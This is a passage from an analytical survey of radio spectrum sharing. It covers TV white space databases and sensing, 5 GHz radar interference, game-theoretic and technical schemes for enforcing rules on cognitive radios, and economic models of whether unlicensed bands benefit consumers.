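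Regulators first tried large-scale secondary access in the television white spaces, channels that no station uses in a given area. In 2004, the FCC proposed opening them, and it later asked whether devices should have to detect signals as weak as −116 dBm. It recognised that a detector that was too sensitive would make the channels useless, and that a single detector might miss a station hidden by an obstacle.

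In 2007 FCC engineers found that a Microsoft prototype did not detect television signals reliably, which the company blamed on a damaged component. In 2008 they tested prototypes from Adaptrum, Motorola, Philips and the Singapore institute I2R, indoors and outdoors. These could detect television signals to some extent but were less reliable at detecting wireless microphones, which theatres and broadcasters use in the same channels. Microphones move around, and their signals are weak and lack the standard pilot tone that makes a television station easy to find.

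In November 2008 the FCC responded by requiring devices to determine their location, check an online database of incumbents and sense other signals, as Sports Video Group's *FCC Adopts Rules for Unlicensed TV White Space Devices* (2008) reported. The sensing threshold was −114 dBm, roughly a thousandth of the signal power that a digital television set needs.

Seventeen petitions asked the agency to reconsider parts of the order. TV Technology's *FCC to Issue Second White Spaces Order* reports that broadcasters wanted to keep sensing, which they called "a critical means of protecting against interference". Sahai, by contrast, responded to the difficulty of sensing with a slide titled "thank goodness for database priority!"

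In *Unlicensed Operation in the TV Broadcast Bands* (September 2010), the FCC dropped the sensing requirement for devices with location and database access, so they need only the database to find a free channel. This method suits television stations well because they stay in one place and the FCC already knows their frequencies, powers and antenna heights. The FCC calculates each station's coverage with standard curves, which it considered accurate enough after long use. A fixed device must consult the database before it transmits and at least once a day afterwards, according to a later FCC order.

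The database could also protect microphones without detecting them. Licensed users could register where they would operate. Fixed devices on the same channel then had to stay at least 1 kilometre away, and portable devices, which use much less power, had to stay at least 400 metres away. The FCC also reserved two channels nationwide for microphones, enough for about 16 of them. Large events that needed more could register their unlicensed microphones 30 days ahead.

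Removing the sensors meant losing measurements of television signals that might have corrected errors in the predicted coverage. Adaptrum had asked the FCC to add such information to the databases, but the FCC replied that devices would no longer be collecting it. The FCC still encouraged companies to develop sensing, which it expected to be vital for opening other bands.

Few people used the white spaces. Werbach, in *The Wasteland* (2011), thought they would probably be the only desirable low-frequency spectrum that the United States would open for the foreseeable future. By 2017, the FCC had bought back 84 megahertz of television spectrum from broadcasters, mainly for mobile networks, and then moved many of the remaining stations to new channels. For years, nobody could be sure which white spaces would survive. Equipment remained expensive, and in 2017 the databases listed fewer than a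 thousand fixed devices, compared with about 400,000 CBRS stations in 2024. The low uptake is poor evidence against databases, since CBRS also relies on them, and it is no evidence that sensing would have done better.

### Thresholds set for the worst case

Supporters of autonomous radios reply that sensing looked bad because the FCC set the threshold for the worst case. A radio on a rooftop had to be as sensitive as one behind a building, and a weak transmitter as sensitive as a powerful one.

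McHenry and colleagues tested the threshold in the field. They worked for the Shared Spectrum Company, which developed sensing radios and so had a stake in the result. At six locations in northern Virginia, they put one detector indoors, such as in a hotel room, and another outdoors, such as on a van, 2 to 15 kilometres away. The pair avoided a channel if either detected a station. The engineers counted it as harm if the pair would have transmitted inside a station's coverage area or within 10 kilometres of it.

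For 100-milliwatt devices, McHenry and colleagues found that a threshold of −108.5 dBm caused minimal harm. The FCC's proposed threshold of −116 dBm was more than five times as strict. For 10-watt devices, which can interfere at a greater distance, the FCC's threshold was too lax, and they recommended −118.5 dBm. The objection to a single threshold is therefore sound, although setting thresholds by transmit power would make some of them stricter.

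The experiment's conditions favoured cooperation more than those of many real installations would. Its detectors were several kilometres apart, too far for one building to shadow two of them, but one building can easily shadow both a router and a laptop in the same flat. The experiment also covered only six locations around one city and 13 channels, which is too small a sample to show how often a rare failure would occur across the country.

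False alarms also remained common at the recommended thresholds. Outside the stations' coverage areas, the detectors rejected a channel 20 to 40 per cent of the time because they picked up a distant station. They detected a real signal, but a signal can be detectable where no viewer needs it. A database that records the boundary of the coverage area avoids this mistake. For fixed incumbents with public records, better sensors would therefore reduce the advantage of databases but not eliminate it.

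The case for autonomy is stronger where a database can't track changes quickly enough. Woyach notes that gaps lasting minutes or seconds may be hard to coordinate through a database, but nearby radios might detect them directly. Sensing also remains necessary when an incumbent moves and won't reveal its position, which is why the 3.5 GHz band has coastal sensors for naval radar.

### Weather radar in the 5 GHz band

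Sensing should work better in the 5 GHz band, where the incumbents include radars. A radar transmits and receives through the same antenna, and a signal weakens by the same proportion in both directions. A device that receives only a faint signal from the radar can therefore barely disturb it, which largely removes the hidden-terminal problem. Radar pulses are also very powerful, which makes them easier to detect.

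In 2003 the FCC opened 5.47–5.725 GHz to unlicensed devices on condition that they detect radar and switch channels to avoid it, a procedure called dynamic frequency selection. A device must listen for 60 seconds before using a channel. If it later detects radar above the threshold, it has 10 seconds to leave the channel and must stay off it for 30 minutes. The threshold is −62 dBm for low-power devices and −64 dBm for higher-power ones. A signal of −62 dBm is about 160,000 times as strong as the weakest signal that white-space devices had to detect.

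The rule nevertheless failed to protect some of the 5.60–5.65 GHz radars that warn pilots of dangerous wind shear near airports. In early 2009 the Federal Aviation Administration found interference at its radar in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and later at other airports. The interference appeared on the display as bright streaks pointing towards the source, which could hide the weather in that direction.

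FCC and NTIA engineers traced the interference mainly to internet providers' outdoor transmitters, which were mounted high up, in line of sight of the radar, and operating on its frequency. These transmitters should have detected the radar easily. In many cases, somebody had switched off radar detection, or had taken a radio approved for a neighbouring band, where detection was not compulsory, and reconfigured it to work in the radar's band. This is much stronger evidence of poor compliance than of a limit on what radios can detect.

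The FCC's first response relied on location. In 2010 it told operators within 35 kilometres of one of these radars to stay at least 30 megahertz away from its frequency, and the internet providers' trade association set up a voluntary register of nearby transmitters. The FCC also stopped approving new equipment that could start a network at 5.60–5.65 GHz. When it reopened those frequencies in 2014, it changed the laboratory test signals to more closely resemble those of the airport radars and required manufacturers to secure their software against changes by users.

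## Whether rules can be enforced on radios that change frequency

FCC and NTIA engineers could trace the interference at airport radars because most of it came from fixed transmitters that stayed on the radar's frequency. A cognitive radio can change its frequency and location. Faulhaber (2008), in *Deploying Cognitive Radio*, warned of "hit-and-run" radios, which cause interference and leave before anyone can identify them.

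### Faulhaber's objection

Faulhaber concluded that users of cognitive radio can break the sharing rules, that they gain by it in the short run, and that nobody can easily detect and punish them. Software controls the radio, so its owner could download a modification that raises the power or overrides the sharing protocol. The owner would get a better connection, and strangers would suffer the interference. A conventional transmitter tends to interfere in the same way each time, which gives investigators a chance to find it. A radio that keeps changing frequency leaves no such pattern, especially if it is also moving.

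Faulhaber's precedent was citizens band (CB) radio, a short-range service popular with American drivers in the 1970s. Some owners raised their power from 4 watts to as much as 100, which disrupted television reception and other CB users' conversations. In the late 1970s the FCC received 35,000 to 50,000 complaints a year, far more than it could handle. Cognitive radios could be harder to trace, because CB sets stayed within one narrow band. But most proposals for policing cognitive radios would give them an electronic identity, a way to be switched off remotely, or both, and CB sets had neither.

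The objection applies to both licences and open access. An exclusive licence is worth less if its holder can't find intruders, and an open band depends on enforceable power limits. The objection also weakens the case for building restraint into devices.

Faulhaber and Farber had earlier proposed an easement for radios that cause no interference. By 2008 Faulhaber doubted that it should apply to all licensed spectrum. Licence holders would have to buy equipment to detect visitors and tell them to leave, and would get nothing in return, because the easement in effect sets the price of idle spectrum at zero. He preferred to let holders lease idle frequencies for periods as short as a second. Holders who are paid for access have a reason to tolerate some interference and manage it well. But leasing doesn't stop people who transmit without permission, so it addresses the complaint about costs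 better than the one about enforcement.

### The regulator as a player

Hellbourg (2026), in *Can Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Protect Passive Radio Sciences?*, treats enforcement as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and followers respond to it. The regulator leads by deciding how much to spend on monitoring and how heavily to punish. Each transmitter then decides whether to obey. It will break a rule if

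G + C > p × F

where G is its gain from transmitting when it shouldn't, C is the cost of complying, F is the penalty, and p is the chance that the regulator detects the violation and attributes it to the right transmitter. C has to be an expense beyond the lost gain, such as the cost of reconfiguring a network, or the formula would count the same loss twice.

Suppose a regulator orders silence for an hour. An operator would earn $600 by transmitting anyway and would spend $400 adjusting its network to comply, so G + C is $1,000. If the penalty is $10,000 and p is 5 per cent, the expected penalty is $500, which is less than G + C, so the operator transmits.

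The regulator can also threaten to withdraw future access. If P is the present value of that loss, the operator complies when

G + C < p × (F + P)

Suppose an operator found guilty loses access for the next 30 periods, each worth $1,000 to it. With a discount factor of 0.95, P is about $14,900. The expected punishment rises to about $1,250, and the operator complies. An operator with a discount factor of 0.5 values the future loss at only about $1,000, so its expected punishment is $550 and it still transmits. Frequent changes of frequency weaken both threats by lowering p. If p falls to 1 per cent, even the patient operator faces an expected punishment of only about $250.

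Hellbourg argues that better detection is often more effective than heavier penalties. In the example, doubling the fine raises the patient operator's expected punishment to about $1,750, but doubling p raises it to about $2,500, because the operator also becomes more likely to lose access. A heavier fine also does more harm when the regulator blames the wrong operator.

Hellbourg also suggests rewards, such as credits that operators earn for staying silent and can later exchange for better access. The model assumes only operators that comply earn these credits. But a regulator that missed a violation would presumably credit the violator too, so it would still need to detect violations.

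### Why radio telescopes need almost perfect compliance

Hellbourg's main concern is radio astronomy, along with satellites and other instruments that measure natural radio emissions from the Earth. Strong interference can overload a telescope's receiver and spoil measurements even at frequencies far from its own. Astronomers who miss a burst lasting a few milliseconds can't observe it again.

Hellbourg proposes "just-in-time quiet zones" for important observations. Each would specify the frequencies, area, period and power limits, as well as who must comply and what happens to violators. One violation can ruin the observation, so if transmitters break the rule independently of each other, the chance of success is

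(1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − q_N)

where each q is one transmitter's chance of violating the quiet period. With 50 transmitters that each violate it 1 per cent of the time, the observation succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. To raise that to 99 per cent, each transmitter could violate no more than about one quiet period in 5,000.

This result depends on the violations being independent. Violations by separate companies, each with its own equipment and incentives, are likely to be at least partly so. If one faulty database instead caused all 50 violations at the same time, a 1 per cent failure rate would leave 99 per cent of observations intact. Some violations will be accidents, such as a badly configured transmitter or a late message, and penalties can reduce these only by making operators more careful.

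Even if every transmitter complied with the rules, a lawful one outside the zone could still spoil an observation inside it, because layers of air sometimes trap radio waves and carry them hundreds of kilometres. Hellbourg would enlarge the zone when the weather makes this more likely. The electronics in monitoring receivers also emit radio noise that could interfere with a nearby telescope, so most of the monitoring has to happen farther away.

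For these reasons, Hellbourg would keep permanent protection for established quiet zones and the most important frequencies, such as the hydrogen line at a wavelength of 21 centimetres. Astronomers can't move that observation to another band, because the physics of hydrogen sets the frequency. Dynamic access would be allowed in neighbouring bands only if all of several conditions held:

- Astronomers have some choice of when or at what frequency to observe.
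- The transmitters are few, identifiable and subject to effective rules.
- The regulator is very likely to detect violations and identify who committed them.
- Field measurements have confirmed that the safety margins are large enough.

For the most sensitive bands, this amounts to administrative assignment. A market would have trouble deciding when a quiet period is worthwhile, because that depends on whether its value to science exceeds the transmitters' total cost of complying, and science has no market price to compare with a phone company's revenue. Hellbourg's argument is much weaker for ordinary communications, where a transmitter can usually resend a lost packet.

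### Identity marks in the signal

A regulator can raise p by making each radio's signal traceable to its source. Hellbourg favours adding a faint watermark to the waveform used by Wi-Fi and modern mobile networks. An investigator could match the watermark to a transmitter without requiring the operator to disclose its activity continuously.

Woyach mentions another method, which gives each radio its own pattern of compulsory silences. If an incumbent loses packets while a radio is silent, that radio can't be responsible. Suppose every radio must stay silent in a random half of all time slots. If the incumbent loses seven packets, the chance that an innocent radio was free to transmit during all of them is less than 1 per cent. If radios are silent in only a tenth of the slots, it takes 44 lost packets to reach the same confidence. Faster identification therefore leaves radios less time to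 transmit, and the calculation assumes a single culprit.

Marks of either kind identify a lawful radio that malfunctions, but someone who modifies a radio to break the rules may also be able to remove its mark. In *Enforcing Dynamic Spectrum Access with Spectrum Permits*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2012) therefore treat the absence of a valid mark as evidence of a violation. They compare their system to police patrols, which deter speeding without a speed limiter in every car.

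In a system called Gelato, a user who acquires the right to a frequency receives a secret number. The user's radio repeatedly applies a one-way function to that number to produce a chain of keys, then broadcasts the keys in reverse order, for example one a minute. A patrol can check that applying the function to each new key gives the key broadcast before it, but an eavesdropper can't reverse the function to find the next key. The radio embeds the keys by repeating some of its data across frequencies, so a patrol can read them without decoding the user's messages.

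The repetition used about 5 per cent of the signal's capacity. In tests, patrols misread fewer than 5 per cent of permits once the signal was about four times as strong as the noise. Yang and colleagues equate that strength to a range of 200 to 300 metres for an outdoor Wi-Fi access point. A cheat might transmit at the same time as a lawful user and hide behind that user's permit. The system caught at least 95 per cent of such cheats indoors if their signal was at least a quarter as strong as the lawful one, and about 80 per cent outdoors.

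These are good results for a prototype, but they measure the chance of detection only when a patrol is nearby. If a patrol is within range one day in a hundred, p is below 1 per cent even with a 95 per cent detection rate. The patrol must then find the offender, because it can't tell from a missing permit who is transmitting, and Faulhaber's moving radio may have left by then. Permits work best for short exclusive rights, since Yang and colleagues assume that only one user may hold a frequency at a given place and time.

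### Spectrum jails

In *A technical framework for light-handed regulation of cognitive radios*, Sahai, Woyach and colleagues (2009) looked for a way to regulate these radios without dictating their design. Woyach's thesis develops the idea into a "spectrum jail", a period in which a radio that has caused harm may not transmit.

A database gives each radio a token that lets it operate for a limited time. The token doesn't list the free channels, which the radio may find by any method. If the radio interferes with an incumbent and the identity system traces the interference to it, the database responds to its next request with a jail token. The radio must then stay silent in all its bands until the sentence ends. Waiting may be little penalty for some battery-powered devices, so their sentence would also make them waste energy. Before the radio is sold, a laboratory needs to check only that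 it obeys its tokens, regardless of the quality of its sensors.

Woyach lets radios find their own gaps because a database may be too slow. Suppose an incumbent transmits in 30 per cent of time slots, at random. A radio that could react in every slot could use the other 70 per cent. A database that assigns ten slots at a time can offer only the roughly 3 per cent of blocks in which all ten slots are idle.

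Punishment alone doesn't always make honesty the better strategy. Suppose the incumbent transmits in 90 per cent of slots. When it is active, the system catches a cheat in 80 per cent of slots but also wrongly punishes an honest radio in 10 per cent. For every 100 slots outside jail, an honest radio uses the 10 idle ones and goes to jail 9 times, while a cheat uses all 100 and goes to jail 72 times. The cheat sends about 1.4 messages per jail sentence and the honest radio 1.1, so the cheat still does better however long the sentences are.

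Woyach's solution is to require that each radio also has a "home band", licensed or unlicensed, where it doesn't have to look for an incumbent. A cheat in the incumbent's band then risks losing the home band as well. The threat deters every rational radio, even one that can't find a single gap honestly, if

average sentence > 1 / (a × k × b)

where a is the share of time the incumbent transmits, k is the chance of catching a cheat that interferes with it, and b is the size of the home band relative to the incumbent's. The next table assumes that k is 80 per cent.

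| Incumbent transmits | Home band relative to incumbent's band | Minimum average sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | Equal | 2.5 slots |
| 50% of the time | One tenth | 25 slots |
| 5% of the time | Equal | 25 slots |
| 5% of the time | One tenth | 250 slots |

In the first row, a cheating radio could transmit in two bands but would spend half its time in jail, so on average it would send no more than if it had stayed in its home band. As the home band shrinks towards nothing, the jail sentence needed to deter cheating grows without limit. Congestion in an unlicensed home band has the same effect, because a jailed radio then loses less. Supporters of open access can therefore argue that good unlicensed bands make rules easier to enforce elsewhere.

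The sentence also grows without limit as the incumbent becomes less active, because a cheat then rarely collides with it. Woyach would have regulators set a minimum level of activity below which an incumbent loses this protection. That rule would suit emergency services poorly, since they may be silent for days and then need the band at once. Woyach suggests giving them either their own band or a beacon that sends all other radios back to their home bands.

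### Wrongful punishment

A regulator that fixes one jail sentence before radios are sold must make it long enough to protect the least active incumbent it has promised to protect. A longer sentence also keeps honest radios in jail longer when they are wrongly blamed. Suppose the regulator sets the sentence at 25 slots to protect incumbents that transmit only 5 per cent of the time. If an honest radio shares with an incumbent that is active half the time, and the system wrongly blames the radio in 10 per cent of the slots in which the incumbent transmits, the radio will spend about 56 per cent of its time in jail. It would do better to stay in its home band, and the gaps in the incumbent's band would go unused. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, the radio spends about 11 per cent of its time in jail and gains by sharing.

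The identity system's chance of catching cheats determines how long punishments must last, and its rate of false convictions determines whether honest radios use the band at all.

Woyach prefers jail to fines partly because a company can treat a fine as a price. Some parents, for instance, would willingly pay a fine for collecting a child late from school because it buys them an extra hour of childcare. A regulator would also struggle to estimate what an illegal transmission is worth to every possible user, whereas it can bound the data rate a radio could gain. A follower of Coase might reject the first argument and want the transmission to go ahead if it was worth more than the harm it caused, which a well-chosen fine would allow. Jail makes more sense where the regulator has already decided to protect the incumbent, whatever the newcomer would pay.

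The main model has only one newcomer. Woyach begins to extend it to several but leaves most of that work for later. This is a serious gap, because many radios that are harmless individually can cause harm together. An identity system might correctly identify a hundred radios near a receiver without determining which of them should stop.

*From Spectrum Regulation to Computational Enforcement* (2026) tests a rule that restricts the largest contributor to the interference first. The tests used artificial scenarios, and nobody has proved that the rule is fair or that operators can't manipulate it. For example, an operator might replace one strong transmitter with several weaker ones so that each ranks lower and is restricted later.

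### False accusations and the limits of punishment

An incumbent can abuse the system too. It may falsely report interference to remove a newcomer from its band. Woyach would discourage this by penalizing the incumbent for each report, perhaps with a short period of silence. The penalty must be large enough to deter false reports but small enough that the incumbent still reports real interference. An incumbent could also transmit meaningless data to make its band look busy, or let a preferred partner use the band to keep others out.

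Muthukumar and Sahai, in *Fundamental limits on ex-post enforcement and implications for spectrum rights* (2017), analyse what a regulator can promise an incumbent if it relies on punishment after the fact. It can't promise that newcomers will always be honest, but it can set punishments that limit harmful interference to the incumbent, whichever newcomer becomes able to use the band. This is useful to a mobile network, which can tolerate some interference, but would be of little use to a telescope that can tolerate almost none.

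Newcomers get a weaker promise, because no system can guarantee to all of them that the incumbent will never make false reports. Muthukumar and Sahai show that "compatible" newcomers can trust the incumbent when the band offers them an attractive enough opportunity. A company thinking of building a network in somebody else's band would need to know whether it belonged to that group. An exclusive licence avoids this risk because its holder doesn't depend on an incumbent's honesty.

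### Certification and expiring permissions

A regulator can instead try to prevent violations before a radio goes on sale, traditionally through certification that limits what the device can do. West, Maas and colleagues observe in *SpectraCert* that sharing schemes typically support only radios locked to one frequency band and power setting. Regulators generally have no technical way to enforce changing licences on more flexible radios. A locked radio can't roam across the spectrum as Faulhaber feared, but it loses much of the flexibility that makes cognitive radio useful.

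Certification in this form suits phones that operate in licensed bands and simple devices such as Wi-Fi routers, but not autonomous radios, because a laboratory can't test every situation they may meet. Yang and colleagues also doubt that anyone can make a flexible software radio completely tamper-proof, and expect an arms race between designers and attackers.

In *Time-Limited Leases For Innovative Radios*, Chapin and Lehr propose permissions that expire. Each radio would contain a small, secure component with a clock and control over the transmitter. Unless the component received a signed extension before the deadline, it would shut the radio down or restrict it to simpler functions. The manufacturer could issue extensions automatically, and the regulator could stop them if the radio caused trouble.

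Permissions that expire are more reliable than a remote "kill button". A radio that is switched off or out of range when the order to stop is sent may never receive it, and could later start transmitting again. If its permission expires, a radio that receives no renewal eventually stops. For example, if permissions last 30 days and the regulator stops renewals ten days into a radio's permission, that radio can transmit for at most 20 more days. A one-day permission would reduce this to less than a day, but would need 30 times as many renewals and could cut off honest users after a short network failure.

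The component has to be secure even if the owner controls the rest of the radio. Otherwise an owner could set the clock back a week and keep transmitting. Chapin and Lehr suggest preventing this with a satellite navigation receiver, a battery-powered clock or signed time messages. They accept that the system can't stop a dishonest manufacturer from building in a secret way to extend its own permissions. Regulators would need legal penalties for that, and manufacturers are much easier to find than hit-and-run radios.

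Expiring permissions would also make it easier to take back an open band, which Werbach and Peha both worry would be hard. If devices in the band needed renewals, the regulator could announce an end date and require each device to update or stop. Owners might still object, but the regulator wouldn't have to find and collect millions of devices.

Chapin and Lehr identify two main limits. Some harm, such as interference with life-critical communications, is unacceptable even for a short time, and preventing it still requires thorough testing before sale. The regulator also can't decide whose permission to withhold unless it knows which devices caused the interference. Chapin and Lehr suggest that radios keep a log of their recent decisions, which investigators could request by radio from all the devices near a complaint. An owner who had tampered with the software might falsify the log, so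 the log would help more with faults than with deliberate cheating.

Preventing violations before radios are sold burdens every device, including the great majority that would never have caused trouble. Detecting violations afterwards mainly affects offenders, but someone has to suffer interference first and then show who caused it. Prevention is therefore better for protecting radars, telescopes and emergency services, while detection is more attractive where the harm is small and reversible.

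Neither approach gives much support to radios that share spectrum entirely on their own. Spectrum jails come closest, because they let each radio choose its frequencies, but they depend on a database that can stop it from transmitting. Expiring permissions fit central coordination best, since somebody must issue the renewals, though a licence holder could also use them to make sure a tenant leaves on time. The authorisation signal that phones need in the 3.5 GHz band is a strict form of expiring permission.

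## Whether unlicensed spectrum leaves consumers better off

Customers may not gain from an unlicensed band even if every radio in it obeys the rules, because the companies that run the radios can change their prices in response. *The Cost of Free Spectrum* (Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues, 2015) models a phone company that holds an exclusive licence and faces new competitors in an unlicensed band. The model was motivated by the television white spaces, where signals travel far enough for the newcomers to offer a rival wide-area service.

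### Price plus congestion

In the model, customers compare services by "delivered price", the price they pay plus the cost to them of slow service when a band is crowded. If one band has a lower delivered price, customers move to it until congestion removes the difference. Two services that both keep customers must therefore have the same delivered price.

Competition drives the price of unlicensed service down to the cost of serving one more customer, which the model sets at zero. Suppose two companies both charge $10. Their customers share the same band and suffer the same congestion, so a company that cuts its price to $9.99 takes all of the other's customers. The companies keep undercutting each other until the price reaches zero. The incumbent can offer unlicensed service too. It has some reason not to undercut, because cheap unlicensed service draws customers away from its licensed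 band, but Nguyen and colleagues prove that it still gains more than it loses from a small enough price cut.

Suppose service is worth 1 to everyone and the total number of customers is 1. If x of them use the licensed band, each suffers congestion of x. If x of them use an unlicensed band of width C, each suffers x/C. Without an unlicensed band, an incumbent that charges p attracts customers until p + x = 1. Its revenue is p × (1 − p), which is highest at a price of 0.50. Half the customers then buy the service, but they gain nothing, because the price and the congestion are 0.50 each and together equal the value of the service.

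The next table shows what happens as the unlicensed band widens. Consumer surplus is the value customers get from the service minus its delivered price. Social welfare is consumer surplus plus the incumbent's revenue.

| Width of unlicensed band (C) | Incumbent's price | Incumbent's customers | Incumbent's revenue | Consumer surplus | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
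| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.240 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.207 | 0 | 0.207 |
| 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.184 | 0.066 | 0.250 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.042 | 0.583 | 0.625 |

Up to a width of 0.50, the unlicensed band serves only people who previously had no service. They crowd into it until congestion uses up all its value, so welfare doesn't change. At 0.50 everyone has service, so any further customers must come from the incumbent, leaving a band with congestion below 0.50 for one with congestion of 1. Nobody new gets service and total congestion rises, so welfare falls by 17 per cent.

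The incumbent causes this by raising its price. At a width of 0.60, it could keep its price at 0.50, serve 0.44 of the customers and earn 0.219. If it raises the price to 0.60, it keeps 0.40 of the customers and earns 0.240. It loses only 9 per cent of its customers when it raises its price by a fifth, because those who leave make the unlicensed band more crowded and less attractive to the rest. If it had kept its price at 0.50, welfare would have risen to 0.281.

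When the unlicensed band is wider than 0.71, it is too good for the incumbent to profit from crowding it further. The incumbent starts to cut its price, and consumers begin to gain.

Nguyen and colleagues compare this with Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows traffic down because each driver chooses the fastest route. Here, a company's price causes the harm. In their example, the loss is largest when service is worth 2 and the incumbent already serves everyone, so the new band can only increase congestion. The paper's main text gives this loss as 62 per cent, but the calculation in its appendix shows welfare falling to 62 per cent of its original level, a loss of 38 per cent.

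These losses fall on the incumbent. Nguyen and colleagues prove that if all customers weigh congestion alike, adding an unlicensed band beside a single incumbent never raises the delivered price, so it can't harm consumers. Their measure of welfare counts a dollar of the incumbent's revenue the same as a dollar of benefit to customers, so it can favor licensing even when consumers get nothing. If the new band has a width of 1, licensing it to either the incumbent or a rival would bring total welfare to 0.50, all of it going to the companies. Leaving the band unlicensed would bring total welfare to 0.375, of which consumers would get two-thirds.

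### Customers who differ

Unlicensed spectrum can leave consumers worse off if some of them mind congestion more than others. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, a group of size 1, perhaps people who make video calls, values the service at 1.60 and weighs each unit of congestion at 0.40. A second group, of size 1.3, values the service at 0.85 and weighs congestion at 0.10.

Without an unlicensed band, the incumbent charges 0.62 and serves everyone. The first group has a surplus of 0.06 and the second has none. When a narrow unlicensed band opens, some of the second group move to it and the incumbent raises its price to 0.67. The first group's surplus still rises to about 0.21, because the licensed band is less crowded.

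When the unlicensed band reaches about 6 per cent of the width of the licensed one, the incumbent can earn as much from the first group alone as from both groups. It stops serving the second group and raises its price to 1.20, leaving the first group with no surplus. The second group has only the narrow unlicensed band, where about 60 per cent of them find no service worth having and the rest gain nothing. Consumers as a whole are then worse off than without the band, and remain so until its width reaches about 16 per cent of the licensed band's. The first group remains worse off until it reaches about 38 per cent.

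Nguyen and colleagues prove that this kind of price jump occurs at some width whenever a single incumbent would otherwise serve both groups. Consumer surplus always falls at the jump, but it falls below its original level only in some cases.

The harm depends on the unlicensed band being narrow and busy. Nguyen and colleagues expect little harm in rural areas, and suggest limiting the number of device permits where demand is high. They also assume that unlicensed service competes directly with the phone company's. In their model, congestion grows with a whole city's traffic, but a home router reaches only a few neighbours, so the model is a better guide to wide-area service in television channels than to Wi-Fi. The model also treats investment as already made, so a company that expects a price of zero can't stay out of the market. It leaves out any new product that an open band might make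 possible.

### How much the result depends on demand

The worked example exaggerates the loss by assuming that everyone values service equally. In *Comparative Statics On The Allocation Of Spectrum*, Subramanian, Honig and Berry (2013) let values vary evenly between zero and a maximum, so that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. They prove that a narrow unlicensed band beside a monopolist still reduces total welfare. But if the maximum value and the width of the licensed band are both 1, their formulas imply that welfare never falls by more than about 0.6 per cent, and that the loss disappears once the unlicensed band is about a seventh as wide as the licensed one. Consumers gain even when the unlicensed band is narrow, because the monopolist cuts its price.

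With the same demand, a regulator might add a second band of width 1 in several ways. The next table is for the case where companies set prices and only one holds a licence at first.

| Use of the second band | Companies' revenue | Consumer surplus | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second band | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.156 |
| Licensed to the incumbent | 0.167 | 0.056 | 0.222 |
| Licensed to a new rival | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.247 |
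| Unlicensed | 0.042 | 0.170 | 0.212 |

Consumers do best with an unlicensed band, while total welfare is highest with a licensed rival. Subramanian and colleagues' own formula for two rivals corresponds to companies that choose how many customers to serve instead of setting prices. It puts consumer welfare at 0.08 and total welfare at 0.24, so the ranking stays the same.

If many small companies held licences to both bands, total welfare would reach 0.25, the highest possible, but consumers would still get only 0.125. Competing licence holders charge each customer for the congestion they cause others. In the unlicensed band, customers don't pay this charge, so they use the band more than is efficient and keep more of the benefit.

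The companies' revenue isn't necessarily lost to the public, since the government can collect some of it by auctioning the licence. A regulator that cares about consumers therefore also has to consider who benefits from the auction proceeds. In the AWS-3 sale, the main beneficiaries were phone companies.

### Companies that use both bands

In these models, customers buy either licensed or unlicensed service. In practice, a phone company can move its customers between the two without telling them, as happened with LTE-U. The effect on consumers then depends on how the company uses this ability.

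Adams and Yoo (2023) argue in *Braess's Paradox in Wireless Broadband?* that the customer behaviour Nguyen and colleagues predicted in the television bands did not occur, partly because those bands were so cumbersome to access. Their own model lets the company decide which traffic to offload. They had no direct data on what customers would pay to avoid congestion, so they estimated it from studies of more than 330 million hourly records from a North American internet provider. They assumed the company had 70 megahertz of licensed spectrum and varied the width of the unlicensed band.

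The company alternates between exploiting the unlicensed band and competing with it. When the unlicensed band is fairly narrow, the company raises its price and offloads onto that band some customers who tolerate delay, such as people who mostly use email. As the unlicensed band widens, the company cuts its price to compete. When the band is wider still, the company reserves its licensed band for customers who need fast service and charges them all that the service is worth to them, and consumer surplus drops to zero. The cycle then repeats as the unlicensed band widens further, with the company offloading some of these customers too before it finally competes on price.

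This is the price jump from the earlier model, except that the company moves the traffic itself. Phone companies can now direct traffic this way, so the threat to consumers that Adams and Yoo describe is realistic in that respect. But their analysis follows one representative company, and the result holds only if that company can raise its price without losing customers to a licensed rival. That would be harder in a city with several strong networks.

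In *The impact of bundling licensed and unlicensed wireless service*, Wang and Berry (2018) find that using both bands can instead help everyone. In their model, an incumbent charges one price for a bundle of licensed and unlicensed service, roughly like a phone plan that includes Wi-Fi hotspots, and its customers spend a share α of their time on the unlicensed band. If α is small enough, an incumbent and a single newcomer both earn more than they would without bundling. The incumbent relieves congestion on its licensed band but leaves the unlicensed band clear enough for the newcomer to charge a positive price.

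Whatever the widths of the two bands, some value of α also gives consumers more than they would get if the newcomer held an exclusive licence to the second band. But the incumbent may not choose that value. Suppose its licensed band has a width of 1 and the unlicensed band is so wide that it never becomes congested. Society would do best if customers spent all their time in the unlicensed band, but the incumbent maximises its profit by keeping them there only about 13 per cent of the time. If its licensed band is wider than 4/3, the incumbent doesn't use the unlicensed band at all.

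The newcomer's profit also disappears if a second newcomer arrives, because the two then compete the unlicensed price down to zero. Companies and customers end up where they would be without bundling. Wang and Berry conclude that if entry costs money, at most one newcomer would enter. This weakens a common argument for unlicensed spectrum, that free access brings in many competitors. Companies may still enter if they earn money another way, such as by selling equipment or advertising.

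### The value of future inventions

All these models compare prices for a service that already exists. In *The Case for Unlicensed Spectrum* (2011), the economists Milgrom, Levin and Eilat argue that most of the benefit may come from services nobody has invented yet. Milgrom is best known for designing spectrum auctions, so the argument doesn't come from a general distrust of markets. However, Google commissioned the study, according to TV Technology's *New report cites need for balance of unlicensed, licensed spectrum*, and the company wanted access to the television white spaces.

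Milgrom and colleagues describe unlicensed spectrum as "an enabling resource". An inventor can sell a new wireless product without first negotiating with a licence holder, which might be a competitor. Their examples include Bluetooth, the radio tags that shops attach to goods, and systems that send large amounts of data across a room. They also credit unlicensed devices with making licensed services more useful, as Wi-Fi did for smartphones. Conversable Economist's *Can Auctioning the Spectrum Go Too Far?* (2011) quotes them on earlier estimates that existing unlicensed uses were worth $16 billion to $37 billion a year in the United States, which they considered too low.

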